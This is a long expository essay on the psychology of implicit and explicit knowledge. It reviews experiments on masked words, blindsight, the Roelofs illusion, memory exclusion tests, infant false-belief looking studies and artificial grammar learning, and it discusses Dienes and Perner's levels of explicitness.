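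How well people can name the masked word depends on how the experimenter asks. In 1984 Jim Cheesman and Philip Merikle distinguished two thresholds. People say they cannot see words below the subjective threshold, but they can still pick out the right word more often than chance when they have to choose, unless it is also below the lower, objective threshold. Cheesman and Merikle flashed colour words before patches of colour, and found that a conflicting word slowed people down when it was between the two thresholds but not when it was below the objective one.

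Tzelgov, Ganor and Yehene claimed that people are conscious of flashed words they can name. They based this on a similar experiment from 1997, which presented one of eight words for varying lengths of time. The word interfered with colour naming only when people could report it more often than chance. Perner and Dienes replied that their theory predicts this result. In their view, the same "blue" state that interferes with naming a red patch also makes "blue" come to mind when the person has to choose a word, so the two effects should appear together.

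This is consistent, but it makes the lowest level harder to identify. If people can name a word correctly more often than by chance without attributing it to anything, their success does not show that they represented the event. The main evidence that they did not represent it is that they say they saw no word, but they might also say this out of caution.

Tzelgov and colleagues described another possible sign of missing predication. People saw words briefly and later mistook words with similar meanings for the ones they had seen, as if they had taken in a meaning without attaching it to a particular word. Perner and Dienes thought these errors probably had more to do with memory than with perception. Someone who sees a word clearly may also confuse it with a synonym after a delay, and that mistake would not show that they had failed to connect the meaning with the word when they read it.

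### A patient who did better by guessing

The blindsight patient G.Y. lost most of the primary visual cortex on one side of his brain in childhood. In experiments Anthony Marcel published in 1993, G.Y. had to indicate whether a light had come on in the blind part of his visual field. He did better when asked to guess than when asked to report what he saw.

Inviting people to guess could just make them more willing to say "yes". They would then detect more lights, but they would also give more false alarms, saying "yes" when there was no light. Suppose that someone who is asked for a report says "yes" on 50% of trials with a light and 40% of trials without one. If guessing only made this person more willing to say "yes", the figures might rise to 70% and 61%, and the answers would be about as informative as before. If the figures became 70% and 30%, the person would be distinguishing the two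 kinds of trial better. G.Y. improved in this second way.

Dienes and Perner propose that G.Y. represented light but did not attribute it to any event, so he had nothing to report about the trial. When he guessed, however, "light" came to mind more readily if there had been a light.

This explains why G.Y.'s accuracy depended on the instruction. A weak signal alone does not explain that, because a signal of fixed strength should support the same accuracy under either instruction. But the instruction might also have changed how G.Y. attended or how hard he tried. The result comes from one patient, and it does not show whether he lacked a representation of the event or the confidence to rely on a faint impression.

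### An illusion that misleads reports but not jabs

A person in a dark room sees a small target inside a large rectangular frame. If the frame is to the left or right of straight ahead, the target seems shifted in the opposite direction. This illusion is called the induced Roelofs effect. The psychologist Bruce Bridgeman found that it affected people's reports of where the target was but not their immediate attempts to jab it with a finger. When they had to wait four seconds before pointing, it affected their pointing too.

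In *A Sensorimotor Map of Visual Space*, Bridgeman (2000) concludes that the brain holds two representations of visual space, one for perception and one for visually guided behaviour. The effect of delay would make sense if the representation for behaviour has no memory, so that the perceptual one has to guide the hand after a few seconds.

Dienes and Perner thought that the system guiding the hand might leave predication implicit, representing a location to be hit without representing which object was there. Perner and Dienes later suggested that time might be crucial, because a visual representation may last long enough to influence a movement but too briefly for the rest of the mind to attribute it to an object or mark it as a fact.

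On this view, the action system should have difficulty when there are two targets, because it would need to represent which one to hit. But Bridgeman's commentary described an experiment in which information about which object to hit did pass from the perceptual system to the action system.

Perner and Dienes offered two interpretations. The action system may represent individual objects, in which case its knowledge is one step more explicit than they had thought, though it still does not represent factuality. Alternatively, the perceptual system may give the action system only a region of space to act on, and the action system could then hit whatever is there without representing it as an individual. Bridgeman and a co-author had already given this second explanation in 1998, so it was not devised to defend the theory. This possibility means the experiment cannot show whether the action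 system uses predication, because a choice between two objects in different places is also a choice between two places.

#### One distorted map instead of two maps

Dassonville and Bala (2004), in *Perception, Action, and Roelofs Effect*, argue that the illusion does not require two representations. They noticed that the two tasks differ in more than the type of response. People reported the target's location by comparing it with a row of positions they had learned earlier, whereas they needed only its direction from their own body to jab it. An error in the report could therefore come from the remembered row rather than the target.

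In their account, the frame shifts a person's sense of where straight ahead is. Call the target's true direction *t* and the shift in the apparent midline *m*. The brain registers the target relative to the apparent midline, at *t* − *m*. An immediate movement starts from the same shifted midline, so it goes to

*m* + (*t* − *m*) = *t*

and lands on the target. The two errors cancel. For a report, the person compares *t* − *m* with positions learned when there was no frame, and nothing cancels the error. If the frame disappears and the person waits, the midline drifts back to a smaller shift, *m*′. The remembered target moves with it, so a delayed movement goes to

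*m*′ + (*t* − *m*) = *t* − (*m* − *m*′)

and misses by the amount the midline has drifted.

Dassonville and Bala tested this with eye movements instead of jabs. Ten students took part in each experiment, and the frame was either centred or shifted five degrees to one side. Each figure in the table is the difference between the effects of a left and a right frame. A positive figure means a shift away from the frame, and a negative figure means a shift towards it.

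| Task | Immediately | After 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Press a key to report which learned position the target was in | 1.47° | 1.37° |
| Look at where the target was | −0.01° | 0.60° |
| Look at one of the learned positions | −1.61° | −0.87° |
| Look straight ahead | −1.08° | −0.56° |

The frame pulled the learned positions towards it by about as much as it pushed the reported target away, as one would expect if the distorted memory caused the errors in the reports. The effect of delay also fits. Over the four seconds, the error in looking at the target grew by 0.61°, while the distortion shrank by 0.74° for the learned positions and 0.52° for straight ahead. The immediate shift in straight ahead was only two thirds as large as the shift in the learned positions, but one would not expect perfect agreement with ten students per experiment.

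A further experiment separated the effect of the delay from the effect of the frame disappearing. When the frame stayed on during the four seconds, the eye movements were accurate. This counts against Bridgeman's suggestion that the action system has to rely on another system's memory, because the students had to remember the target for just as long.

Dassonville and Bala also asked students to look at the missing corner of a rectangle, which they could find only by using the other three corners. An action system that does not use context should not be able to do this, so the perceptual system would have to guide the eyes, and the illusion should affect where they land. But immediate eye movements were accurate.

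These results do not rule out two maps, as Dassonville and Bala acknowledge, but both maps would have to be distorted in the same way. Their own account, in which the errors caused by a shifted midline cancel out, may also be incomplete. It does not explain why even immediate reaches can show the illusion when people have to locate the goal relative to another object, as Taghizadeh and Gail (2014) found in *Spatial task context makes short-latency reaches prone to induced Roelofs illusion*.

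The Roelofs effect therefore no longer supports the difference in explicitness that Dienes and Perner propose. If the same representation of the target underlies both the accurate movement and the mistaken report, the difference comes from what people compare it with. The action system might still leave predication implicit, but showing this would require other evidence.

### Remembering a word from a list

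Suppose that Anna has studied a list of words that included "butter". Dienes and Perner distinguish four states that she might be in later.

| What Anna represents | What becomes explicit | How it might show |
|---|---|---|
| "Butter" | The property | When she completes a word beginning with "but", "butter" comes to mind more easily |
| "'Butter' was on the list" | The event, and that this is a fact | She can use the word, or avoid it, because it was on the list |
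| "I know that 'butter' was on the list" | Her knowing it | She says that she knows the word was there |
| "I experienced 'butter' on the list" | How she came to know it | She says that she remembers seeing it |

The last two states correspond to a distinction that memory researchers already used. In a remember/know test, people who recognise a word say "remember" if they recall the experience of seeing it, perhaps because it reminded them of breakfast. They say "know" if they are aware that the word was on the list but don't recall seeing it. On Dienes and Perner's account, a person who remembers also represents where the knowledge came from. This metarepresentation is part of representing that one knows, so the difference between "know" and "remember" falls within the upper part of their scale.

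In the commentary *Applying a theory of implicit and explicit knowledge to memory research* (1999), Mulligan doubted that experiments could establish four separate states. Even "remember" and "know" might reflect different strengths of memory rather than different kinds. People may say "know" when a word's strength in memory passes one cutoff and "remember" when it passes a higher one.

Perner and Dienes replied that the researchers Mulligan cited accepted that the distinction was real, though they questioned some of the evidence for it. They added that anyone can tell by introspection that recollecting an event differs from finding something familiar. This argument is persuasive for the bottom two rows of the table. Introspection helps less in separating the second row from the third, because the ascent routine leads so easily from one to the other.

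#### Leaving out the words one has studied

The psychologist Larry Jacoby developed a way to separate the first row from the others. People study a list and then complete the beginnings of words. In the inclusion test, they are told to use a word from the list if they can. In the exclusion test, they are told to use any word that was *not* on the list, much as Debner and Jacoby told people to avoid a flashed word. If Anna represents only "butter", and not that it was on the list, she has no reason to reject it in the exclusion test.

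Jacoby used the two tests to estimate how often each kind of memory was at work. Let *R* be the probability that a person recollects that the word was on the list, and *A* the probability that it comes to mind automatically. In the inclusion test, either is enough to produce the word. In the exclusion test, people produce it only when it comes to mind and they fail to recollect it. If *R* and *A* are independent,

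Inclusion = *R* + *A*(1 − *R*)

Exclusion = *A*(1 − *R*)

Subtracting the exclusion rate from the inclusion rate gives *R*. If people use studied words 60% of the time in the inclusion test and 30% in the exclusion test, *R* is 0.30 and *A* is 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43.

The commentators Vokey and Higham suggested defining implicit and explicit knowledge by this kind of control, instead of by dissociations (cases in which something affects one measure but not another). Perner and Dienes agreed that control and explicitness are closely related, but argued that Jacoby's method itself depends on dissociations. The equations make assumptions, such as that *R* and *A* are independent, and researchers can trust the equations only if some conditions change one estimate but not the other. Dividing people's attention while they study, for example, lowers *R* but has little effect on *A*.

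The method also makes fewer distinctions than the four rows do. To leave out "butter", Anna needs to represent that it was on the list, but she doesn't have to recall seeing it. She may have searched her memory for the word, or it may have come to mind by itself and she then recognised it. *R* covers all of these cases.

#### Can the levels explain how the tests come apart?

Since each level includes the ones before it, a person who knows that "butter" was on the list must also represent "butter". The commentator Goshen-Gottstein argued that anyone who passes a direct test should therefore also show an effect on indirect tests. Yet in 1995 John Gabrieli and colleagues had described a patient with damage to the right occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, who performed normally on direct tests of memory but poorly on an indirect one.

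Perner and Dienes pointed out that the patient was impaired only in visual priming, since hearing a word or thinking about its meaning still had the usual effect. They concluded that the tests drew on different facts. The direct test required knowing that a word had been on the list, and the indirect test depended on what the word looked like. The hierarchy orders the elements within a single fact, so it is consistent with a person retaining one fact and losing another.

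Goshen-Gottstein also cited a 1982 experiment by Endel Tulving and colleagues, in which people were no more likely to complete a word they recognised than one they did not recognise. If recognising a word involves everything that completing it requires, people should complete recognised words more often. Perner and Dienes answered that the result is equally puzzling for theories with separate memory systems, whose proponents must explain why people do not use explicitly stored information in the indirect test, word completion. They cited ACT-R, a computer model of the mind with a single memory store. The model reproduces the result because it can retrieve a word's spelling independently of the fact that the word was on the list.

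These replies show that the findings are compatible with the hierarchy. But most of the explanation comes from assumptions about which facts a test draws on and how people access them, and the levels do not supply those assumptions.

The levels help more in explaining why people tend to like things they have come across before, even if they do not recognise them. The commentator Bornstein asked whether the framework could deal with feelings as well as knowledge. Perner and Dienes suggested that an earlier encounter leaves a representation of what the object is like, without attributing this to a particular object at a particular time. That representation can make the object more pleasant when the person sees it again. The person is then conscious of liking the object but not of having seen it before, because "I like this" is a fully explicit representation of a different fact.

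### Objects that infants do not tell apart

In the commentary *A developmental theory of implicit and explicit knowledge?* (1999), Poulin-Dubois and Rakison complained that Dienes and Perner had not matched their levels to the changes in the first years of life. Perner and Dienes tried to do so in their response, but called the attempt very speculative.

At four and a half months, infants use movement to work out how many objects there are. An experimenter repeatedly shows them an object going behind a screen on the left and then an object emerging from behind a screen on the right, with nothing crossing the gap. The infants then look longer if the experimenter reveals only one object than if there are two, as though they expected two.

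Fei Xu and Susan Carey found in 1996 that appearance does not have the same effect until much later. A blue rubber elephant and a red toy truck came out from behind a screen one at a time. One object could have made all the movements, but no single object could be both a blue elephant and a red truck. Infants did not seem to conclude that there were two objects until they were about 12 months old.

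Perner and Dienes proposed that younger infants use continuous movement to identify one object but do not attribute "red" and "truck", or "blue" and "elephant", to it. Without predication, there is no contradiction to notice. This illustrates well what the level could mean in a mind without language. But infants would behave the same way if they attributed the features to the object and then forgot them while it was out of sight, so the experiment does not show that they lack predication.

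### Looking in one place and pointing to another

In 1994 Wendy Clements and Josef Perner told children a story in which a character leaves an object in one place, A, and someone moves it to another, B, without the character knowing. The character still believes the object is at A and is about to come back for it. From about the age of three, most children looked at A, as if they expected the character to appear there. But when the experimenter asked where the character would appear, the same children pointed to B.

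Clements and Perner interpreted the looking as implicit knowledge of where the character would appear, and the later ability to answer correctly as explicit knowledge. On Dienes and Perner's scale, the representation "character at A" can direct a child's eyes without being marked as something that will happen. To answer a question about what will happen, the child needs to represent the character's appearance at A as a fact.

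The commentators Sabbagh and Clegg suggested that the children knew the answer but could not suppress a habit of indicating where things really are. Perner and Dienes considered another version of this idea, in which the children point to B to help the character find the object. Both versions attribute the error to weak self-control, and children start to pass false-belief tests at about the age when their self-control improves.

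A 1997 follow-up by Clements and Perner makes this explanation less likely. The children had to move a mat to where the character would appear. Those who moved it spontaneously put it at A about as often as they looked there. Those who hesitated were more often wrong. If the problem were an impulse that children cannot suppress, hasty responses should be worse than deliberate ones. However, the children were not assigned to be quick or slow, so those who hesitated may have differed from the others in other ways.

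Perner and Dienes also noted that self-control is just as closely related to another version of the test, in which children watch the character search in the wrong place and explain why. This version involves no obvious impulse to suppress. Perner's explanation for the link is that both abilities require the same insight. To resist an urge, children have to understand that it can make them do something they do not want to do, just as a false belief can make people search where they do not really want to search.

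The explicitness of the knowledge behind eye movements can depend on the task. The commentators Goldin-Meadow and Alibali considered the knowledge children reveal in gestures while solving mathematical problems more explicit than the knowledge behind the looking. Perner and Dienes agreed that the two differ. A child who does not look at A will miss the character's return, so looking is part of following the story, whereas the gestures represent the child's reasoning without being a step in it. But when a child solves a mathematical problem, eye movements might represent the reasoning just as gestures do.

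#### What the replications found

Researchers later used anticipatory looking to test children too young to answer questions. *Action Anticipation Through Attribution of False Belief by 2-Year-Olds*, which Southgate, Senju and Csibra published in 2007, reported that 25-month-olds correctly anticipated what a person with a false belief would do. Many psychologists took this as evidence that children understand beliefs long before age four.

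The result has not replicated well. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021), Hernik, Kampis and colleagues tested 160 children aged 24 to 26 months with the original stimuli and procedure. Two of the original researchers took part. The team concluded that the method does not reliably lead children to predict actions, so it cannot be used to assess whether two-year-olds understand false beliefs.

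Kaltefleiter, Schuwerk and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence for goal- and mixed evidence for false belief-based action prediction*, followed 185 children and tested them at two, three and four years with a different version of the task. In an earlier study, three- and four-year-olds had looked in line with the false belief more often than chance when the researchers combined two kinds of trial. The larger study did not find this at any age. The null result at four is especially informative because many children that age can say where the character will search. If their gaze were a more sensitive measure than their answers, it should have revealed this knowledge.

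Children still succeed in some studies. *Evidence of spontaneous mentalizing in children with Cornelia de Lange*, from 2025, includes a group of 34 neurotypical children whose looking matched a character's false belief more often than chance. But their looking did not reliably match the character's belief when it was true, which should have been at least as easy, so it is uncertain whether they were following beliefs in either case.

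The largest study so far, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025), addressed the simpler question of whether a character's knowledge or ignorance affects where people look. Participants watched a game of hide-and-seek in which the chaser either knew or did not know where the other character was hiding. The 703 adults looked towards the hiding place when the chaser knew, and showed no such preference when the chaser did not.

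The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, looked towards the hiding place in both conditions, more so when the chaser was ignorant. Much like three-year-olds who point to B, they seemed to follow where the hidden character really was. Zimmer, who helped to run the project, suggests in a dissertation that the films may partly explain this result, because their timing differed between the conditions and the chaser moved back and forth more when it knew the hiding place. The collaboration now plans to test adults with true and false beliefs, but Zimmer advises against doing the same with toddlers until researchers have tested these explanations.

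Anticipatory looking can still show that toddlers expect people to pursue their goals and that adults consider what others know. But it no longer gives good reason to think that two-year-olds understand false beliefs. In its review of the literature, *Evaluative contexts facilitate implicit mentalizing* similarly reports substantial support for the method in adults but many failures in young children.

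Clements and Perner's finding is somewhat more secure than the claims about two-year-olds. They tested older children with a narrated story, their mat experiment did not rely on eye movements, and they claimed less. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* lists simpler explanations for success on looking tasks, such as a rule that people go to where they last saw something. A child could follow this rule without representing beliefs, which would be a serious problem for the claim that infants understand false beliefs. But Dienes and Perner's account requires only that the child expects the character to appear at A, however the child arrived at that expectation.

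Still, Kaltefleiter and colleagues' results with three- and four-year-olds weaken the case that implicit knowledge comes first, because children should look correctly at these ages if it does. Group averages for looking cannot test the hierarchy either, because it concerns children who look at A and answer B on the same occasion. To support it, a large replication would have to record both responses from each child and show that this combination is more common than inattentive looking would produce.

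## How can an experiment show that people know something without knowing that they know it?

Adults, unlike young children, can say how sure they are of an answer. Researchers therefore look for attitude-implicit knowledge in adults by comparing how often they are right with how often they think they know the answer. This requires a task on which people know more than they realise. Researchers usually use artificial grammar learning, which Arthur Reber introduced in 1967.

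### Learning an artificial grammar

An artificial grammar is a set of rules for building strings of letters. The small grammar below has three positions. You build a string by starting at position 1, writing one of the letters available there and moving to the position that letter leads to.

| Position | Letters available |
|---|---|
| 1 | M leads to 2; V leads to 3 |
| 2 | T leads back to 2; X leads to 3 |
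| 3 | R leads to 2; M ends the string |

This grammar produces MTXM, because M leads to position 2, T stays there, X leads to position 3 and M ends the string. It also produces VRTXM but not VTRXM, which has the same letters, because V leads to position 3, where no T is available.

Reber used a larger grammar. He asked people to memorise some of its strings without telling them that the strings followed rules. He then told them that there were rules, without explaining them, and asked them to classify new strings as grammatical or ungrammatical. Dienes reports in *Conscious versus unconscious learning of structure* that people on this task are right 60% to 70% of the time, depending on the materials, when guessing would give 50%.

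Reber's participants found it hard to describe the rules, and he took this as evidence that their knowledge was unconscious. Dienes recounts that even David Shanks, a psychologist who doubts that unconscious knowledge exists, could put very little of his knowledge into words, despite enormous effort, when he tried an implicit learning task himself.

But people may fail to describe something they consciously know. Dienes lists several reasons in *Subjective measures of unconscious knowledge*. People may be too unsure of a rule to state it, or they may have forgotten it by the time the experimenter asks. Someone who classified strings by their similarity to remembered ones may not mention this if they think the experimenter wants to hear about rules.

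People may also know something simpler than the grammar. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, had some people study grammatical strings and others study only a list of the letter pairs in them. The two groups' judgments of new strings did not differ. With the small grammar above, someone who remembers the pairs could reject VTRXM because they never saw VT. Perruchet and Pacteau argued that conscious knowledge of such pairs could explain the judgments, without any unconscious knowledge of the grammar.

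Confidence ratings help because researchers can use them without knowing what people have learned. People should be more confident when they can consciously rely on something they learned, whether it is a rule, a letter pair or a remembered string.

### Two criteria for unconscious knowledge

In these experiments, people classify a string and then say how confident they are. The experimenter defines "guess" as having no basis at all for the answer, so that they might as well have flipped a coin. Researchers then apply two criteria:

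- The guessing criterion finds unconscious knowledge when people beat chance on answers they call guesses.
- The zero-correlation criterion finds unconscious knowledge when confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

Suppose Ben, Carla and Daniel each classify 100 strings and get 65 right. Each says that 40 of the answers were guesses and is sure of the other 60.

| | Guesses right | "Sure" answers right | Guessing criterion | Zero-correlation criterion |
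|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 26 of 40 (65%) | 39 of 60 (65%) | Met | Met |
| Carla | 20 of 40 (50%) | 45 of 60 (75%) | Not met | Not met |
| Daniel | 24 of 40 (60%) | 41 of 60 (68%) | Met | Not met |

Ben has learned something about the grammar, but he cannot tell when he is using it, since he is right equally often whether he feels sure or not. Carla can tell, because her guesses really are guesses. Daniel has both kinds of knowledge. His confidence is a guide to his accuracy, yet he is right more often than chance when he thinks he is guessing. (A single person could get 24 of 40 right by luck, so researchers test the criteria on groups.)

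Researchers often measure how confidence relates to accuracy by subtracting a person's average confidence when wrong from their average confidence when right. If "guess" counts as 50% confidence and "sure" as 80%, Ben's average is 68% whether he is right or wrong, so his difference is zero. Carla's averages are 71% when right and 63% when wrong, a difference of 8 points. Daniel's are 69% and 66%, a difference of about 3.

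Both criteria concern the attitude. When Ben correctly classifies VRTXM and calls his answer a guess, he does not represent that he knows it. But the criteria do not show how much of the content he represents. Dienes and Altmann point out in *Transfer of implicit knowledge across domains* that the content could be explicit even when the attitude is not. Ben might represent "this string is grammatical" and take it for a guess. However, he sees one string at a time, as in the naming game, so he could also answer correctly by representing only "grammatical".

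### Accurate guesses

In a 1992 thesis, Chan compared people who had memorised strings with people who had searched for rules. Confidence and accuracy had a correlation of .54 among those who searched for rules but only .20 among those who memorised, who were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

When people who had memorised strings rated letter pairs, the correlation rose to .47. This supports Perruchet and Pacteau's claim that people consciously know some of the pairs. But if this knowledge had also produced all their judgments of whole strings, one might expect their confidence to be about as good a guide to the accuracy of those judgments. However, it may be harder to tell how good a judgment is when it combines several pairs.

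Dienes, Altmann and colleagues (1995), in *Unconscious Knowledge of Artificial Grammars Is Applied Strategically*, reported five experiments that used both criteria. People classified strings well above chance even when they believed they were literally guessing. By the guessing criterion, about a third of their answers could have come from purely unconscious knowledge. The zero-correlation criterion gave less consistent results. Confidence was a particularly poor guide to accuracy when the strings had more than three letters and people saw them one at a time.

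Generating random numbers as a secondary task made people less accurate when they had some confidence in their answers, but not when they were guessing. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend only on what people say about their confidence. If guesses came from the same process as confident answers, we would expect distraction to harm both. But guesses are already closer to chance, so they have less room to get worse.

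#### From letters to colours

Dienes and Altmann tested whether people could apply unconscious knowledge to new material. Forty volunteers studied either strings of letters or rows of coloured squares. They then classified both kinds of material, and nobody told them which colour corresponded to which letter. A person could still notice, for example, that two rows both begin with a repeated element.

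The design also removed the need for an untrained control group. Half of the volunteers studied one grammar and half studied another, but all classified the same mixture of items from both grammars. Each item was therefore grammatical for one half and ungrammatical for the other. People could score above 50% on average only if they had learned something from the items they studied.

| Studied | Classified | Right overall | Extra confidence when right | Right when guessing |
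|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Colours | 73% | 5.5 points | 63% |
| Letters | Letters | 75% | 5.5 points | 63% |
| Colours | Letters | 58% | 1.4 points | 63% |
| Letters | Colours | 55% | 0.3 points | 60% |

With the material they had studied, people resembled Daniel. They guessed better than chance, and their confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. With new material, they were more like Ben. They still guessed better than chance, but the relation between their confidence and their accuracy was too small to distinguish from zero.

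The guesses on new material were at least as accurate as the answers overall. Answers given with some confidence therefore seem to have been no better than guesses, although this comparison is rough because it averages over people who guessed different numbers of times. The result suggests that people can apply what they have learned flexibly without conscious knowledge, contrary to what psychologists commonly suppose.

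The knowledge was only partly abstract, however. In another experiment, people studied either colours or the written names of those colours. They were right 67% of the time when tested on the kind of material they had studied, but only 62% to 64% when tested on the other kind. Everyone knew which name went with which colour, so the drop in accuracy must have come from knowledge that was tied to how the items looked.

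#### Two kinds of knowledge or two uses of it?

Dienes and Berry (1997), in *Implicit learning*, reviewed this research and preferred to define implicit knowledge as knowledge that people do not realise they have. They conceded that convincing evidence was still lacking. Whittlesea and Dorken (1997), in their reply, also titled *Implicit learning*, argued that such tests separate two uses of knowledge, not two forms of it. They thought researchers should study how people process information in different situations instead of trying to isolate learning without awareness.

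This is a serious objection to the claim that people have separate systems for conscious and unconscious learning. It is a weaker objection to Dienes and Perner's hierarchy, which requires only that someone can use a representation as knowledge without representing that it is knowledge. The same stored knowledge might produce a guess on one occasion and a confident answer on another.

### Choosing between two grammars

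In one of the 1995 experiments, people studied two grammars and then classified strings according to only one of them. Dienes, Altmann and colleagues found that people could apply whichever grammar they chose, with no detectable tendency to apply the other. Dienes later noted that they could do this even when they believed they were completely guessing. A 2008 study by Wan, Dienes and Fu found the same.

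This need not contradict Dienes and Perner's view that voluntary control requires consciousness, because the participants presumably did consciously intend to use, for example, the first grammar. They could have that intention without realising, when "grammatical" came to mind a moment later, that they knew the answer.

The finding does show that people had more than a general feeling of having seen such strings before. They had studied both grammars, so strings from both should have felt familiar. They must have had some other way to tell the two apart, unless intending to use one grammar made its strings feel more familiar.

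We can't infer much more about what people represented. A simple computer program could store the letter pairs from each grammar in a separate list and compare a new string with whichever list an instruction selected. It would apply either grammar on demand without representing that it knew anything. People could therefore use the grammars selectively even if their knowledge was well below the level of attitude.

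People cannot always control whether they use what they have learned. In a serial reaction time task, they respond to a series of events that follows a hidden pattern, and later try to produce the next element. Fu, Dienes and Fu (2010) asked people either to follow the pattern or to break it. Dienes reports that when people said they were guessing, they followed the pattern as often when told to break it as when told to follow it. They had some control when they had some confidence in their answers.

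The difference may arise because the tasks demand different kinds of control. To choose a grammar, people can decide in advance what to compare the strings with. To break a pattern, they must notice that the element that comes to mind fits it, and then reject that element. Dienes concludes that a lack of control is usually a good sign of unconscious knowledge when people have enough time, but that having control does not show that the knowledge is conscious.

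### Knowing that a string fits and knowing why

Native speakers of English know that "a big red car" sounds right and "a red big car" sounds odd. They are confident about such judgments and usually right, so they would meet neither criterion for unconscious knowledge. Yet many of them could not state the rule for adjective order, so they seem obviously to have unconscious knowledge that the criteria do not detect.

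The reason is that the speakers have two kinds of knowledge, and confidence ratings concern only one of them. Dienes and Scott call these judgment knowledge and structural knowledge in *Measuring unconscious knowledge*. In an artificial grammar experiment, judgment knowledge is knowing whether a particular item has the learned structure, such as "MTXM is grammatical". Structural knowledge is knowledge of the structure itself, such as "an M can start a string", which people use to make those judgments. It may consist of rules, remembered strings, fragments of strings or connection strengths in a neural network.

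According to higher-order thought theory, a person needs a separate thought to make each of these conscious. "I know that MTXM is grammatical" makes the judgment knowledge conscious but leaves the structural knowledge as it was. Three combinations are common:

| Structural knowledge | Judgment knowledge | How the answer seems to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Unconscious | Unconscious | A guess |
| Unconscious | Conscious | An intuition that the answer is right, without knowing why |
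| Conscious | Conscious | The result of a rule or a memory |

Dienes and Scott assume that people who consciously know the structure will also consciously know whether an item fits it. The exception would be someone who applies a correct rule but thinks the rule is only a guess.

The distinction fits the scale of explicitness well, because the scale orders the elements within a single fact. "MTXM is grammatical" and "an M can start a string" are different facts, so a person's knowledge of one can be fully explicit while that of the other is attitude-implicit or even less explicit. Dienes therefore recommends that anyone who calls knowledge unconscious specify its content.

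If people's judgment knowledge is unconscious, their structural knowledge is too, since people who think they are guessing are not aware of any structure that supports their answer. But conscious judgment knowledge doesn't show whether structural knowledge is conscious. Reber urged researchers to separate "knowing that we know" from "knowing what we know", and other psychologists complained that people might become confident in their judgments while their learning was still implicit.

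Tests of control have the same limitation. An English speaker asked to produce an ungrammatical sentence can easily do so by thinking of sentences and choosing one that sounds wrong. Success on such an exclusion test requires conscious judgment knowledge, but the speaker may have no idea which rule the sentence breaks.

### Asking where an answer came from

To find out whether structural knowledge is conscious, Dienes and Scott asked people after each classification what it was based on. People chose one of these categories:

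- Guess: the answer had no basis, and they could just as well have flipped a coin.
- Intuition: they had some confidence that the answer was right but no idea why.
- Memory: they remembered particular strings, or parts of strings, from the training.
- Rules: they used a rule from the training that they could state if asked.
- Pre-existing knowledge: they used something they already knew about letter patterns.

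Hardly anyone used the last category. Dienes and Scott treated guesses and intuitions as signs of unconscious structural knowledge, and memory and rules as signs of structural knowledge that was at least partly conscious. People did not have to state a rule, so they had less reason to hide that they had used one for fear it was wrong. They also answered immediately, which left little time to forget.

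#### Repeating the same mistake

In the first experiment, 25 volunteers copied out strings from one of two grammars and then classified 58 test strings twice. They were right 64% of the time and attributed 81% of their answers to guessing or intuition. Guesses and intuitions were each more accurate than chance, so people had unconscious structural knowledge whether or not they knew that their judgments were right. Among the 15 people whose answers allowed a full comparison, accuracy was 65% for guesses and intuitions and 76% for answers from memory or rules.

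Dienes and Scott also examined mistakes. Reber had suggested that conscious knowledge leads people to make the same mistake repeatedly. For example, someone who wrongly believes that no string can start with V will reject VRTXM every time. A person with no such belief might reject it once and accept it the next time.

To measure this, Dienes and Scott compared how often people got a string wrong both times with how often they got it right once and wrong once, averaged over the two orders. If people answered at random, these figures would be equal. Repeated mistakes were more common when people attributed both answers to rules or memory than when they attributed them to guessing or intuition, even though answers attributed to rules or memory were more often correct overall.

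This suggests that the categories reflect a real difference in how people reached their answers. But only ten people gave enough answers of both kinds for the comparison. People may also tend to repeat any answer they feel confident about, and this experiment did not measure confidence separately.

It also gave no support to the idea that guesses turn into intuitions as people come to realise that they know something, because the proportions hardly changed between the first and second run through the test. But each participant made only about a hundred judgments, so the result is weak evidence about people who have been learning a language or a skill for years.

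#### Searching for rules while distracted

In the second experiment, Dienes and Scott varied how 80 people learned. Half tried to memorise the strings and half tried to discover the rules. Within each group, half also said random numbers aloud in time with a metronome during training. Afterwards, everyone classified 60 new strings, rated their confidence from 50% to 100% and said what each answer was based on.

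Without the last question, the conditions of learning would have seemed to make no difference. Accuracy ranged from 63% to 69%, with no reliable differences between the four groups. The conditions did not reliably affect either criterion for judgment knowledge. Across the groups, people were right 57% of the time when their confidence was 50%, which met the guessing criterion. Their average confidence was 69% when they were right and 66% when they were wrong, much like Daniel's, so they also had some conscious judgment knowledge.

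When asked the basis of their answers, people who had searched for rules attributed 50% of them to rules or memory, compared with 40% for those who had memorised. Saying random numbers reduced this share from 49% to 40%. Both differences were in the direction Dienes and Scott had predicted, but neither would have been significant on a two-tailed test.

The effect on accuracy was more informative. Guesses and intuitions were about 60% correct in every group. Answers from rules or memory were generally more than 70% correct, but fell to 60% among people who had searched for rules while saying random numbers. Looking for rules seems to require attention and working memory, but people can acquire unconscious structural knowledge without giving the strings their full attention.

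The distraction in this experiment came during training, so the results show that people need working memory to acquire conscious structural knowledge. Dienes later cited the experiment as evidence that people need working memory to apply such knowledge. That may also be true, but showing it would require distracting people during the test.

People did not always use the categories as Dienes and Scott had defined them. Their average confidence in "guesses" was 56%, when it should have been 50%. This probably does not explain why the guesses beat chance, since people were still right 57% of the time when they chose "guess" and rated their confidence at exactly 50%. Guesses with higher confidence ratings were also not reliably more accurate.

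How people studied the strings may also have mattered. Among those who memorised without distraction, 56% of answers were guesses or intuitions. The figure was 81% in the first experiment, where people only had to copy each string while looking at it. Dienes and Scott suggest that simple exposure may encourage more implicit learning than memorising, though the two experiments also used different strings.

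### Familiarity, reaction times and new material

Later studies replaced the original categories with random choice, intuition, familiarity, recollection and rules. A person chooses "familiarity" when a string feels familiar but they have no idea why. Dienes treats this as a sign of unconscious structural knowledge. In the 2005 experiments, people who relied on such a feeling may have chosen "memory", which counted as conscious. The amount of unconscious knowledge researchers find therefore depends partly on how they classify familiarity. With the newer categories, people typically attribute about 70% of their answers to unconscious structural knowledge and are correct about 65% of the time.

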